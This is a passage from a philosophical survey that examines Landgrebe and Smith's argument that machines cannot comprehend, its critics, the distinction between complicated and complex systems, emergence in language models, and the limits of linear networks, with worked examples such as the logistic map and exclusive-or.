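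Simon objects that "cope" has two meanings here. It could mean doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and the electorate, who could predict all three as accurately as he needed and profit from it. People do not cope in that sense. They don't know whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market, and people lose friends by accident. "Cope" could also mean only managing as well as people actually do. People do cope in that sense, but they may do it with rules of thumb and rough statistics, which computers can also use. Neither meaning makes all the premises true.

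He adds that complexity does not explain coping either, since a hurricane is complex and chaotic but does not last long. Something has to keep the chaos under control. Philosophers who think of the mind as a system physically coupled to its surroundings, and not as a computer, often cite the Watt governor. Its weights swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. But a Watt governor is reliable and predictable, so by Landgrebe and Smith's standards it is a logic system.

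Landgrebe and Smith disown the Coping Argument, saying that they put forward nothing like it in the book. They accept that it has a flaw and invite Simon to fix it. They reject the argument partly because it assumes people have an environmental niche, whereas they think human intelligence can deal with any subject anywhere. They also write that its first premise is false, which is presumably a slip, since that premise is very nearly B2.

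Even so, Landgrebe and Smith keep something close to it. In 2026, they define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately, without preparation, to non-ergodic processes that nobody can model. Simon's question about how well people cope also applies to "adequately". If an adequate response is one an ordinary person might give, nobody has yet shown that it requires more than rough models.

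Acting well also requires less than predicting far ahead, because new measurements can keep errors from accumulating. According to the book, any approximation of a complex system is bound to fail because its results diverge exponentially from reality. But even if a forecast's error doubles every day, someone who measures again each morning with the same accuracy never has to work with more than double the original error. A driver keeps looking at the road, and does not need to know at the start of the journey where every other car will be.

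Landgrebe and Smith could reply that fresh measurements help only if they track the right variables, and that complex systems keep acquiring new ones. This is a better objection than the one about exponential error. A driver who meets a kind of vehicle she has never seen has to notice what matters about it. People can often do this, and how often a trained network can is still an empirical question.

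### Copying one brain, or making something of the same kind

Simon's other reconstruction is the Emulation Argument:

- Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model.
- Brains are among these systems.
- If a brain has no such model, nobody can emulate it in software faithfully enough.
- If nobody can emulate a brain that faithfully, brains are not computers.
- So brains are not computers.

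Simon thinks the problem is the phrase "faithfully enough". Philosophers distinguish a type, such as the hurricane in general, from its tokens, the individual hurricanes. A forecaster cannot say days ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but a programmer can simulate a hurricane that behaves the way hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a program that makes every choice Simon would make, especially when the choice is difficult and he has little information. But failing to emulate that one token would not show that nobody can produce another token of the type, human-level intelligence.

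If "faithfully enough" means reproducing one person's choices, failing to model the brain would not show that brains are not computers. An artificial neural network runs on a computer, yet without its exact weights nobody could copy it well enough to predict everything it will do, because a slightly stronger connection might change a few decisions and lead to very different behaviour later. If "faithfully enough" means producing something of the same general kind, the lack of a perfect model of any one brain does not rule that out.

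Simon compares this with popular music in the 1980s. The SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler, forced beats onto a fixed grid, so it could not reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. People still made music with it, although the music sounded different. To argue that it could not be used to make music, a sceptic would have had to show that music requires those variations. In Simon's view, someone who denies that machines can be intelligent likewise has to show that the differences between brains and machines matter to intelligence.

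Landgrebe and Smith's reply to Simon does not address the distinction between types and tokens, but they could object to the analogy with music. Whether a drumbeat is music depends largely on how it sounds to listeners, whereas Landgrebe and Smith deny that consciousness depends on observers at all. The analogy therefore works well for comprehension as an ability, which other people can judge from a performance, but much less well for comprehension as a conscious grasp.

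### The program and what it describes

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a program can only ever model a logic system, partly because a running program is a process in the computer, which is itself a logic system. Simon replies that "model" has two senses here. A running program is a perfect mock-up of itself, since it does exactly what it does. As a mathematical model, it can also describe something quite different from itself, just as a flat map can describe mountains accurately.

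His example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all change at once according to fixed rules. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A horizontal row of three live cells becomes vertical at the next step, because the two end cells die while the cells above and below the middle come to life, and it turns back at the step after that. Other starting patterns are far less predictable, and one generally has to run the program to find out what they will do.

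Landgrebe and Smith deny that cellular automata model complex systems. They say the automata's output can mimic some aspects of a complex system's output, just as simple rules can generate Penrose's tiling, which never repeats. They likewise argue that ChatGPT's output resembles that of a human intelligence to some extent, but that this does not make ChatGPT a complex system.

This reply conflates two questions. Simon's objection was about whether a program on a simple machine can describe a complex system, but much of the reply is about whether the program is itself a complex system. On the question of description, Landgrebe and Smith say that mathematical models of complex systems are impossible, but this restates B2 and so cannot support it.

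Simon notices a further difficulty with requiring an adequate model to give precise predictions without running the whole simulation. This stricter definition would make B2 easier to defend, because some systems plainly allow no such shortcut. But many computer programs do not allow one either, so they too would count as systems that nobody can model. Landgrebe and Smith could then no longer use the lack of a model to separate brains from computers.

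### Must engineers design everything they make?

Schulz and Hastings accept more of the argument than the other critics. They agree that digital computers can only approximate human intelligence, and that nobody will build a complete artificial brain from a plan. But they disagree that no artificial system could ever be intelligent. On their reading, Landgrebe and Smith define a machine as something that produces outputs its engineers know and intend, and that behaves as a mathematical model predicts. Schulz and Hastings think this definition is too narrow.

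Schulz and Hastings propose wider definitions of "artefact" and "machine". An artefact is anything that results from an intelligent being carrying out a plan with a goal. A machine is a material thing with specialized parts that serves a purpose, and it is either an artefact or has evolved from one. An "evolutionary machine" descends from earlier machines through copying, mutation and survival. They imagine a civilization based on inorganic matter whose engineers make simple bacteria out of carbon compounds. Some of these bacteria drift through space to Earth and evolve into human beings, who would then count as intelligent machines. Schulz and Hastings consider the story highly improbable, but think it only has to be possible to rebut a claim of impossibility. They also mention a real system, DishBrain, in which researchers used feedback to get about 800,000 human neurons in a dish to play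 the video game Pong.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the story comes close to science fiction. They take engineering to be planning and making logic systems, and say that engineers always work from a model with a constant phase space. Evolution changes the phase space, so in their view no machine can evolve. Even a device that nobody has invented yet would be a logic system.

If this is a definition of "machine", it determines what we call the products of engineering, but not what people can produce. Schulz and Hastings themselves say that an intelligent artefact might exist, though it would not be a machine in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. If it is instead a claim about what engineers can do, it conflicts with another part of the reply, where Landgrebe and Smith deny that engineers need a mathematical model to test their products. They point out that there is no such model of how a car tyre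 slows down through friction. Yet people make good tyres, evidently by using rough models and a lot of testing.

Elsewhere in the reply, Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, partly as a joke, that people can create intelligence without mathematics by having children. Parents feed their children and talk to them, but have no equations for the intelligence that results. Producing intelligence is therefore different from modelling it, although this does not show that engineers can do something similar with silicon. The argument from A1 to C needs a reason why machines can only come about through modelling.

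### Is emulation the only way?

The argument therefore depends mainly on A2. Without it, B1 to B4 would rule out only one way of building an AGI, and engineers might still succeed with a design unlike the brain. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer raises a similar doubt, pointing out that the brain does much besides thinking and that it is unclear how many of its processes one would have to emulate to get intelligence alone.

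One reason Landgrebe and Smith give for thinking that the whole system matters is that even a partial disturbance harms the brain's functioning, as in neurological and psychiatric illness or intoxication. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent system needs those parts. A bird with damaged feathers flies badly, but aeroplanes fly without feathers. Some partial failures also leave comprehension largely intact. Stephen Hawking continued to do physics after losing almost all control of his muscles to a disease of the nervous system.

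Their other support for A2 is a process of elimination. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) rejects two ways of programming a machine to master human dialogue. It argues that programmers have no explicitly designed mathematical model of dialogue to start from, and that nobody can extend the models machine learning produces from translation and similar tasks to dialogue in general. This is a better argument than A2 on its own because it does not assume that a machine must work like a brain. But its claim about machine learning needs separate support, because the difficulty of modelling neurons, blood or worms is not evidence for it.

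Training already produces abilities that nobody modelled beforehand, including fluent English. In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith described language models as perfectly computable partial models of mostly correct syntax. They also called the models very effective in software engineering, provided people review the output carefully.

This exposes an ambiguity in B1, the premise that emulating a system's behaviour requires a mathematical model that predicts it. Landgrebe and Smith distinguish explicit mathematics, which a mathematician constructs by thinking, from implicit mathematics, the equations with billions of parameters that result from feeding data into a machine. If B1 requires an explicit model, language models are a counterexample to it for a good part of human language use. If an implicit model is enough, B1 may be true, but B2 must then mean that training can never find a good enough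 model, and evidence that people cannot write the equations themselves does not establish that.

The game of Go helps clarify what B2 would have to show. Landgrebe and Smith agree that AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that learned partly by playing against itself, plays Go better than people do. Its programmers could not have written down its strategy, because they could not play nearly as well. A full-sized board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so training covered practically none of them. Most serious games soon reach a position that nobody has seen before, yet AlphaGo still plays well.

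Landgrebe and Smith argue that recorded conversations are a tiny sample of the possible ones. AlphaGo shows that a tiny sample is not by itself a fatal obstacle. They can reply that Go has a fixed board and fixed rules, whereas the rules of a conversation can change during it. That is a real difference, but their argument then depends on the changing rules and not on the number of possible conversations. They also say that AlphaGo is not intelligent because it cannot find novel solutions to problems it has not encountered. A new position in Go is in one sense such a problem, so they must mean a more radical kind of novelty, such as a change in the game itself.

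People can measure, at least roughly, how much radical novelty a trained system can handle. Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will fail on token sequences absent from their training material, if testers keep renewing the tests. They acknowledge that current models still have some success on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data, though less than on the older tests. They also accept that flaws in the tests would not prove their thesis, because the thesis is that no machine will ever succeed.

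To rule out comprehension, the argument would have to change A2 to say that only an emulation of a brain could comprehend. This claim has even less support than the original, since comprehending one subject requires less than matching people at everything. It looks most plausible if comprehending means consciously grasping something, since the things we know to be conscious have brains. But Landgrebe and Smith do not think that running a program could make a machine conscious, so on their view even a successful emulation would not comprehend in this sense, and the difficulty of emulating a brain would not matter.

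### What survives

The argument does succeed against one common defense of AGI. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is a physical system, so some people conclude that a computer could do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is a conjecture, and that even if it is true, nobody can use it to simulate a brain without the brain's equations and initial state. Rapaport and Simon can accept this, since neither of their positions requires an exact copy of a brain.

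The argument also gives good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon copy a particular person into software. Machine understanding doesn't require such a copy, but the doubt matters to people who hope to survive death as programs. Simon grants that the differences between biological and digital intelligence may affect whether a person could survive the move to software.

The point that good test results guarantee nothing in a changing world also holds. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer suggests reading the whole book this way. He writes that people build things they do not understand all the time, so complexity may not prevent them from building an intelligent machine but may prevent them from ever proving it safe. The lack of a guarantee is much less damaging for comprehension. No teacher can prove that a student will cope with every future question about arches, but nobody concludes that the student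 does not understand arches.

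## Is there a sharp line between complicated and complex, and where do neural networks fall?

According to the plain argument, neural networks are merely complicated at every scale. To defend this claim, a sceptic needs a test that classifies networks as complicated and brains as complex. Researchers have proposed several tests, but they disagree about how to classify even familiar things such as storms and aircraft, and about whether there are two kinds of system at all. If complexity comes in degrees, larger networks might be more complex.

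### Four tests

One might expect a complex thing to need a long description. Mathematicians make this exact with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where x is the object written as a string of digits, p is a program and U is a fixed universal computer. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very low K, because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, since there is no better way to produce it than to list it. So the coin tosses come out near the top of the scale, although nothing in them interacts with anything.

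In *Understanding complexity via network theory*, Vasiliauskaite and Rosas (2020) call a system complicated if it has no short description, and complex if one cannot fully understand it by studying each part alone and then putting the parts together. They acknowledge that some of their terms are not standard. They also warn that a description may be long only because the language is unsuitable. For example, a square wave takes infinitely many sine waves to build, but other mathematical building blocks describe it briefly.

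On these definitions, a system can be complex without being complicated. Programmers can make simulated birds flock by having each one avoid crowding its neighbours, match their direction and stay close to them. These rules are short, but studying one bird alone wouldn't reveal how the flock moves.

Cilliers also rejected description length as a measure of complexity. A reviewer of his 1998 book, *Complexity and Postmodernism*, regretted this and suggested he could have used Charles Bennett's "logical depth", which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A deep object takes a long calculation to produce. A sequence of coin tosses is shallow because the program only copies it out.

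Another test is whether the parts interact non-linearly. In a linear system, the effect of two causes together is the sum of their separate effects. This isn't true of the usual type of artificial neuron. With a weight of 1 and no bias, it turns an input of 3 into 3 and an input of −2 into 0, so the separate outputs add up to 3, but it turns the sum of the inputs, 1, into 1. Neural networks therefore pass this test, but so does a pendulum clock, because the force on a pendulum varies with the sine of its angle. Cilliers's lecture slides, *The Boundaries of Complexity* (2019), list non-linear interaction as one of several characteristics. The others include a large number of components, feedback, openness to the environment, conditions far from equilibrium and a history that matters.

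Amaral and Ottino's test for complexity was self-organization and adaptation, but a system can have one without the other. A hurricane organizes itself out of warm, moist air, but it does not adapt to survive when it reaches land. A finished language model got its organization from training, and its weights no longer change.

In *Randomness and Multi-level Interactions in Biology* (2011), the biologist Marcello Buiatti and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo set a more demanding standard for complexity. They begin with the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who showed in 1892 that three bodies moving under gravity can behave chaotically, although only nine equations determine their motion. They call such a system complex, but only in a minimal, physical sense.

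Organisms, on Buiatti and Longo's account, add several levels of organization, such as molecules, cells and tissues. Each level has its own dynamics, and the levels affect one another. Chance also works differently at different levels. A proton can shift by quantum chance from one DNA base to its partner and contribute to a mutation, which may change the whole organism. They say no physical theory yet covers both quantum and classical randomness, so biologists cannot derive everything that happens in a cell from a single set of equations.

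The same thing can pass one of these tests and fail another. A Boeing 747 has no short description, and the airflow over its wings is non-linear, but it does not organize itself. A hurricane does organize itself, but Buiatti and Longo would grant it at most the minimal kind of complexity. A finished language model is closer to the 747 on all four tests, while a network in training is closer to the hurricane. The brain passes every test, which is presumably why people who prefer different tests all use it as an example.

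### A chaotic program in one line

Chaos is one of Landgrebe and Smith's seven marks, and a very short program can produce it. Start with a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Mathematicians call this rule the logistic map. Starting from 0.2, the first step gives 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64. Starting from 0.2001 instead makes almost no difference at first, but the two sequences soon have nothing to do with each other:

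| Step | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.2001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.6400 | 0.6402 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.8235 | 0.0015 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 | 0.0312 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 | 0.1013 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.7533 | 0.2467 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 | 0.7431 |

The gap sometimes shrinks for a step, but over many steps a small gap typically doubles about once per step. After 13 doublings, 0.0001 becomes about 0.8. Measuring more carefully helps only a little. With a starting error of one part in a trillion, the forecast would still fail after about 40 steps.

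Taken literally, Landgrebe and Smith's one-mark rule makes the logistic map a complex system. But the map is also an algorithm. If an algorithm can be complex, they cannot infer that a neural network is a logic system just because it is an algorithm.

Perhaps chaos should not be on the list. Landgrebe and Smith do not name it among the properties of complex systems in 2026, though they present their list as incomplete. They now put most weight on non-ergodicity, and the logistic map is ergodic. From almost any starting point, the sequence spends a third of its time below 0.25 in the long run, and its average is one half. So chaos can make the next 20 steps impossible to forecast while the long-run statistics remain perfectly predictable. But the one-mark rule still fails without chaos on the list, because Peters's gamble is non-ergodic and as easy to program as the logistic map.

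They could also reply that the marks apply to physical systems and not to equations. A computer running the logistic map is a predictable device that will print the same numbers each time it starts from exactly 0.2. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to machine consciousness, attributes to them the related point that engineers build digital computers to suppress chaotic effects. This is true of the voltages in the chips, but the numbers the chips calculate can still follow a chaotic rule. If "the system" means the chips, every program is a logic system by definition, and we learn nothing from the label about what a particular program does.

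The one-mark rule is therefore too broad. Requiring all seven marks would exclude the logistic map, but it might also exclude the brain. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, points out that researchers dispute how much chaos a healthy brain contains. The brain may instead operate close to a critical point, the border between ordered and disordered activity.

### Two kinds or many degrees?

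In *Collapsing the Complicated/Complex Distinction* (2023), the philosopher Ragnar van der Merwe says he thinks there is no sharp line between complicated and complex systems. On the opposing view, as van der Merwe describes it, complicated systems are closed and a patient investigator can in principle reduce them to rules or parts, while complex systems are open and no investigator can ever reduce them this way. Defenders of this view, including Cilliers and the philosopher Minka Woermann, say that the world itself contains both kinds of system. Van der Merwe accepts that the distinction is useful to scientists but denies that it marks a division in nature.

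He looks at two places where people have drawn the line. One is the boundary between living and non-living things. The weather is a counterexample, since it is not alive but almost everyone counts it as complex. Some software also adapts and copies itself. An embryo develops gradually, with no moment at which it goes from merely complicated to complex.

The boundary between physical systems and the rest is also unclear. Cilliers used a car as his example of a complicated thing, but van der Merwe points out that a car rusts, its tyres wear down, and its surface constantly exchanges atoms with the air. Close up, it is an open system that nobody could predict exactly. Even a gas in a sealed container interacts through gravity with the rest of the universe, although the effect is small enough for physicists to ignore.

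Not all his examples work. He says a water molecule is complex because it has properties, such as viscosity, that hydrogen and oxygen atoms lack. But viscosity is a property of many molecules together, not of a single molecule. And if having a property that the parts lack were enough to make something complex, a pair of scissors would be complex, because neither blade alone can cut paper the way the pair does.

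Defenders of a sharp line can answer the example of the car by pointing out that rust has nothing to do with how a car normally turns fuel into motion, which engineers can model very well. Landgrebe and Smith argue this way when they call a device a logic system with respect to its main function. Van der Merwe objects that a car cannot change from complicated to complex because somebody picks up a microscope. However, a classification can depend on which behaviour one asks about without depending on who is looking. For example, a rope may be strong enough to hold a bag but too weak to hold a piano, regardless of who is looking.

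If a car is complicated as a vehicle and complex as a piece of rusting metal, a network might be complicated as arithmetic and complex in some other respect. The sceptic would then have to say which respect matters for comprehension.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman draws a more precise line. He argues that the universe has made every kind of stable atom but will never make more than a tiny fraction of the possible proteins. A chain of 200 amino acids, with 20 choices for each, has about 10²⁶⁰ possible sequences, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Kauffman calls a system non-ergodic if it does not visit all its possible states in a reasonable time, and he thinks non-ergodicity separates biology from physics.

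But very simple systems can also have more states than they could ever visit. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet nobody will ever play through all its positions. Van der Merwe reports that Kauffman himself lists computer software among the things whose possibilities the universe can never exhaust. By this test, language models fall on the same side as organisms.

Kauffman also argues that in biology nobody can list the possible states in advance, because evolution keeps producing new functions. This excludes Go from complex systems, and it seems to exclude a neural network too, since engineers know from the start how many weights it has. But this compares an organism's functions with a network's parts. If we described an organism and its surroundings as particles, the list of variables would also be fixed, since it would contain only the particles' positions and speeds. New variables appear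 only when we describe functions, such as hearing. Likewise, a network has a fixed number of weights, but in training it may come to use combinations of them in ways that nobody listed beforehand. To show that organisms are open-ended and networks are not, one would have to describe both in terms of functions.

Van der Merwe relies here on the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, who argues that the regularities of physics and biology differ in stability. The law of falling bodies holds under more conditions than the rules of inheritance, but both depend on suitable conditions. He also cites a study of the rat's endbrain in which 244 regions form 60 small subsystems, which combine step by step into four large ones. The subsystems are simpler at lower levels but remain complex at every level.

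Still, van der Merwe goes too far when he concludes that systems are complex "all the way down". No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. A vague distinction can have clear cases, and a brain may well be clearly complex and a bicycle clearly not.

So the sceptic can do without a sharp line and say that comprehension requires a high degree of complexity. But this is a different argument, which needs a scale, a threshold, and a reason to think that no network could reach the threshold. Under the original argument, the sceptic could dismiss bigger networks without examining them, because making a complicated network bigger would not make it complex.

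### Cilliers and neural networks

Cilliers drew a sharp line between complicated and complex systems, and he put computers on the complicated side. But he also thought neural networks were the right way to model complex systems, and he considered the networks themselves complex. His two main examples of complexity were the brain and natural language.

His reasons concerned how a model stores what it represents. In a rule-based program, each symbol stands for something, and explicit rules govern how symbols combine. The programmer decides in advance what is important enough to represent, and the program loses everything else. The program also needs a central control to select which rule applies when, and it fails if that control fails. In a neural network, no single unit has to stand for anything. The network represents things through patterns across many connections, so it can lose some connections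 without entirely losing any one thing it represents.

Cilliers therefore aimed his argument from complexity at the rule-based approach to mind and language, which he associated with Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and Searle. Landgrebe and Smith use Searle's idea about observers against neural networks. They agree with Cilliers that rules written by people cannot capture language, but disagree with him about whether a trained network is just a longer set of rules.

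Under Cilliers's definition, a neural network could be either complicated or complex. He says that the relationships between the components of a complicated thing are "fixed and clearly defined", while a complex thing consists of dynamic, non-linear interactions. A finished language model has fixed connections, but most of them have no clearly defined function, and the activity passing through them changes with every text. His view fits a network better if it is still learning than if its weights no longer change.

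His argument also has a gap, because a model need not share the properties of what it describes. If networks represent language well because they resemble it in structure, that is some reason to call them complex. But it would be better to look for the features of complex systems in the networks themselves.

### The seven marks in a language model

In his review, Simon argues that digital systems can have many of the seven marks, and that deep learning systems have them mainly during training. His reasons come from how networks work, and he gives no measurements. The results depend a good deal on what one takes the system to be. For a language model, they are roughly these:

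| Mark | Trained model with frozen weights | Training run | Deployed system with memory, tools and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary change | No | In part: the weights change, but their number does not | Yes, as people add tools and uses |
| Element-dependent interaction | In part: different types of layer do different jobs | In part: units also acquire roles | Yes |
| Force overlay | No | No | Only in the people and their surroundings |
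| Non-ergodicity | Unclear | Yes, if runs settle in different places | Very probably |
| Drivenness | No: a forward pass simply ends | In part: new examples keep changing the weights | Yes: new requests keep arriving |
| Context dependence | In part, through attention | In part: each adjustment depends on the other weights | Yes |
| Chaos | Not in one pass; possible in long generated texts | Possible | Likely |

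Attention is the part of a language model that calculates, for each token, how strongly to draw on each earlier one. When the model processes the word "bank", it can draw on "river" in one sentence and on "loan" in another. Simon treats this as context dependence, since the parts affect one another differently in different surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith could object that the formula for attention is the same in every sentence. Whether the frozen model counts as context-dependent depends on whether context has to change the rules themselves or only what they produce.

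Force overlay looks like the clearest difference between networks and organisms. Simon suggests judging it inside a simulation, where different simulated forces could act at once, but a language model has nothing that clearly corresponds to gravity or electromagnetism. Force overlay is also the mark with the least obvious connection to comprehension. The number of basic forces at work in someone's head does not seem to matter when she works out why an arch stands.

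Training is non-ergodic because a run can get stuck. The loss is like a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the size of the error. Training moves downhill and can get caught in a local minimum, a valley that is not the deepest one. A run that settles in one valley never visits the others, so its average over a long time can differ from an average over many runs with different starting points.

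It can also be chaotic. Take a toy network with one weight w, and let its loss be L(w) = (4/3)w³ − (3/2)w². Between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest at w = 0.75. The usual training rule gives

new w = w − η(4w² − 3w).

With a step size η of 0.1, a weight that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.244 and gradually approaches 0.75. With a step size of 1, the right-hand side becomes 4w(1 − w), which is the logistic map, and the weight jumps around chaotically and almost never settles. The example shows that the ordinary rule for training networks can produce chaos, but not how often this happens in practice. Engineers choose small steps partly to avoid such instability. Simon suggests that training real networks may be chaotic or nearly so where the path runs along the border between two valleys, because a slight push there decides which valley it ends up in.

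If one mark of complexity is enough, a training run is a complex system. This is awkward for Landgrebe and Smith's claim that engineers can make only logic systems. They can answer that the run is only a stage in production and that customers get the frozen model. But they would then be conceding that engineers can start a complex process without a model that predicts its course and get something useful out of it.

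The deployed system has nearly all the marks of complexity, but largely because it includes people. An airport is also complex if we count the passengers, but its aircraft are still only complicated. If a chatbot and its users together behave unpredictably, the complexity may come from the users. A fairer comparison would leave them out and use a model that keeps records of its own work, uses tools and reads the results. Such a system has feedback and a history, which were both on Cilliers's list, though its weights may still be frozen.

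### Emergence in language models

Another approach, used by complexity scientists, is to ask whether a system has emergent properties, meaning properties of the whole that justify a new and simpler description. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses fluids as an example. One could in principle describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule, but engineers can predict how it will flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without knowing anything about single molecules. Scientists call the move to such quantities coarse-graining.

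Researchers who study language models often use the word "emergence" more loosely, for abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger. In one well-known case, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The jump between the last two sizes looks like a phase transition, such as water freezing.

Some of these jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the correct sum has four digits and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole sum right with probability p⁴. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct sums goes from 6% to 41% to 81%. A follow-up study found that some of the reported jumps became gradual improvements when the researchers used smoother measures, though other researchers doubt this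 holds generally.

Krakauer and colleagues' more basic objection is that even a real jump in performance does not show that anything inside the network has reorganized. A program missing its last line of code fails every time, then works once somebody adds the line, and nobody calls that emergence. The comparison with water is also imperfect because temperature is a single quantity, whereas a language model's "scale" covers an enormous number of interdependent weights and a huge amount of text.

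The paper distinguishes two ways complex structure can arise. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce the structure, as when molecules form a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes in structure from a complex environment. The paper puts language models in the second group, along with organisms, brains and economies. A language model has absorbed a vast amount of text, so its abilities may only reflect what that text contained. To establish emergence, researchers have to find a simpler internal structure that explains the ability.

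This kind of evidence is suggestive but thin. Krakauer and colleagues consider double descent, in which a network's error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again as the network gets bigger. They do not think this shows emergence, because ordinary statistical curve-fitting methods can produce the same pattern. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In an image-processing network, the peak in the error coincided with a change in how the network encoded its features, which suggests that its internal structure had changed as well as its error. Krakauer and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model's loss dropped suddenly at the same time as the model developed a new internal representation of syntax.

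Abrupt changes within a single training run are better evidence of reorganization than differences between large and small models, because they happen in the same network. The best-understood case is a small network that first memorized sums in clock arithmetic and only later switched to a general method.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt the same standard. They consider the case for emergence strongest when a compressed internal mechanism explains the ability. Without such a mechanism, they warn, an impressive performance may be a sophisticated way of filling in gaps between training examples.

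Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A system has an emergent capability if a new internal structure allows it to do some task well. To have emergent intelligence, it must use coarse-grained ideas across a wide range of problems, often by analogy. Their example is the inverse-square law, in which an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists found that this simple relation applies to gravity, electric charge, sound and light. A pocket calculator, by contrast, contains many efficient methods but cannot adapt any of them to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues say that intelligence does "more with less", and conclude that language models have at best shown emergent capability.

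They support this with research on how people and monkeys learn. Both can learn by long trial and error which of two sets of associations applies in a given context, and their brains develop a similar pattern of activity in the process. But a person can also acquire the pattern within minutes if someone explains the task in words. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has shown this kind of reorganization in a language model. Language models do follow new instructions immediately, without any change in their weights, but it is an open question whether an instruction restructures their internal activity in a comparable way.

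Only part of their standard bears directly on comprehension. Finding one compact idea behind many cases is close to what Freeborn meant when he said that Kepler understood more than Tycho Brahe. They also want intelligence to use little energy, but a person who needs a lot of effort to follow a proof may still follow it. The fact that a language model uses far more electricity than a brain is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't understand.

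Their position is a useful check on the plain argument, because all three authors work at the Santa Fe Institute. They treat language models as complex systems that learn, which contradicts the sceptic's first premise, yet they doubt that the models are intelligent almost as much as the sceptic does. Their doubts come from what they think the models' internal structure is like, not from classifying the models as merely complicated.

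### Storms

Even if neural networks turned out to be complex, that would not mean they comprehend. A storm is complex, with feedback, a supply of energy and sensitivity to tiny disturbances, but it doesn't comprehend anything.

This is consistent with the sceptic's claim that comprehension requires complexity, but it means that something else must separate the brain from the storm. One candidate is adaptation, in which a system changes in response to circumstances to keep itself going. But termite colonies and stock markets also adapt, and few people would say that a stock market understands the companies whose shares are traded on it. Another candidate is an internal model of the surroundings, which a brain has and a storm lacks.

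Once the sceptic names such a feature, researchers can look for it directly in a network. If the feature is an internal model, they can do this without settling whether the network is complex. The sceptic would then have to argue that only a complex system could have the feature, and none of the definitions of complexity gives a reason to think so. Simon rejects the impossibility claim, but he still regards how much people use their own complexity when they think as a key open question.

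## Are neural networks linear, and do limits on computation limit understanding?

People who doubt that networks can comprehend sometimes call them "linear", in contrast to the non-linear brain. The word has three meanings that are easy to confuse. A linear function adds up the effects of its inputs. A linear process takes its steps one after another. A linear flow of information runs in one direction, without feedback. A network can be linear in one sense but not the others. Each sense is exact enough for mathematicians to prove things about it, unlike most definitions of complexity.

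### Linear functions

A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and if multiplying the input by a number multiplies the output by the same number. Suppose every layer of a network were linear. The first layer might turn a pair of numbers (x, y) into (x + 2y, y), and the second might turn a pair (u, v) into (u, 3u + v). Together they turn (x, y) into (x + 2y, 3x + 7y), which a single layer could have done. In general,

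W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x,

and the product W₂W₁ is just another table of weights. Biases do not change this, because they also combine into a single list. So a purely linear network with a hundred layers can do no more than a network with one.

Such a network cannot even compute exclusive-or, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. For any function f(x, y) = ax + by + c, the sums f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) and f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) both equal a + b + 2c. For exclusive-or, the first sum is 0 and the second is 2, so no choice of a, b and c will work.

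One non-linear function is enough to change this. With relu(z) = max(0, z), the usual function in artificial neurons, two neurons compute exclusive-or with the formula

relu(x + y) − 2 relu(x + y − 1).

| x | y | relu(x + y) | relu(x + y − 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A single unit of an older type, which outputs 1 if ax + by + c is at least zero and 0 otherwise, also cannot compute exclusive-or. Outputting 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires a + c ≥ 0 and b + c ≥ 0, which add up to a + b + 2c ≥ 0. Outputting 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) requires c < 0 and a + b + c < 0, which add up to a + b + 2c < 0, contradicting the first sum.

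The computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this kind famous in 1969. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that their claim can be read in two ways. The narrow reading is that single-layer networks cannot represent certain functions, which is provably true. The broad reading is that even networks with several layers could not handle complex functions at any practical size, a conjecture that has not held up well.

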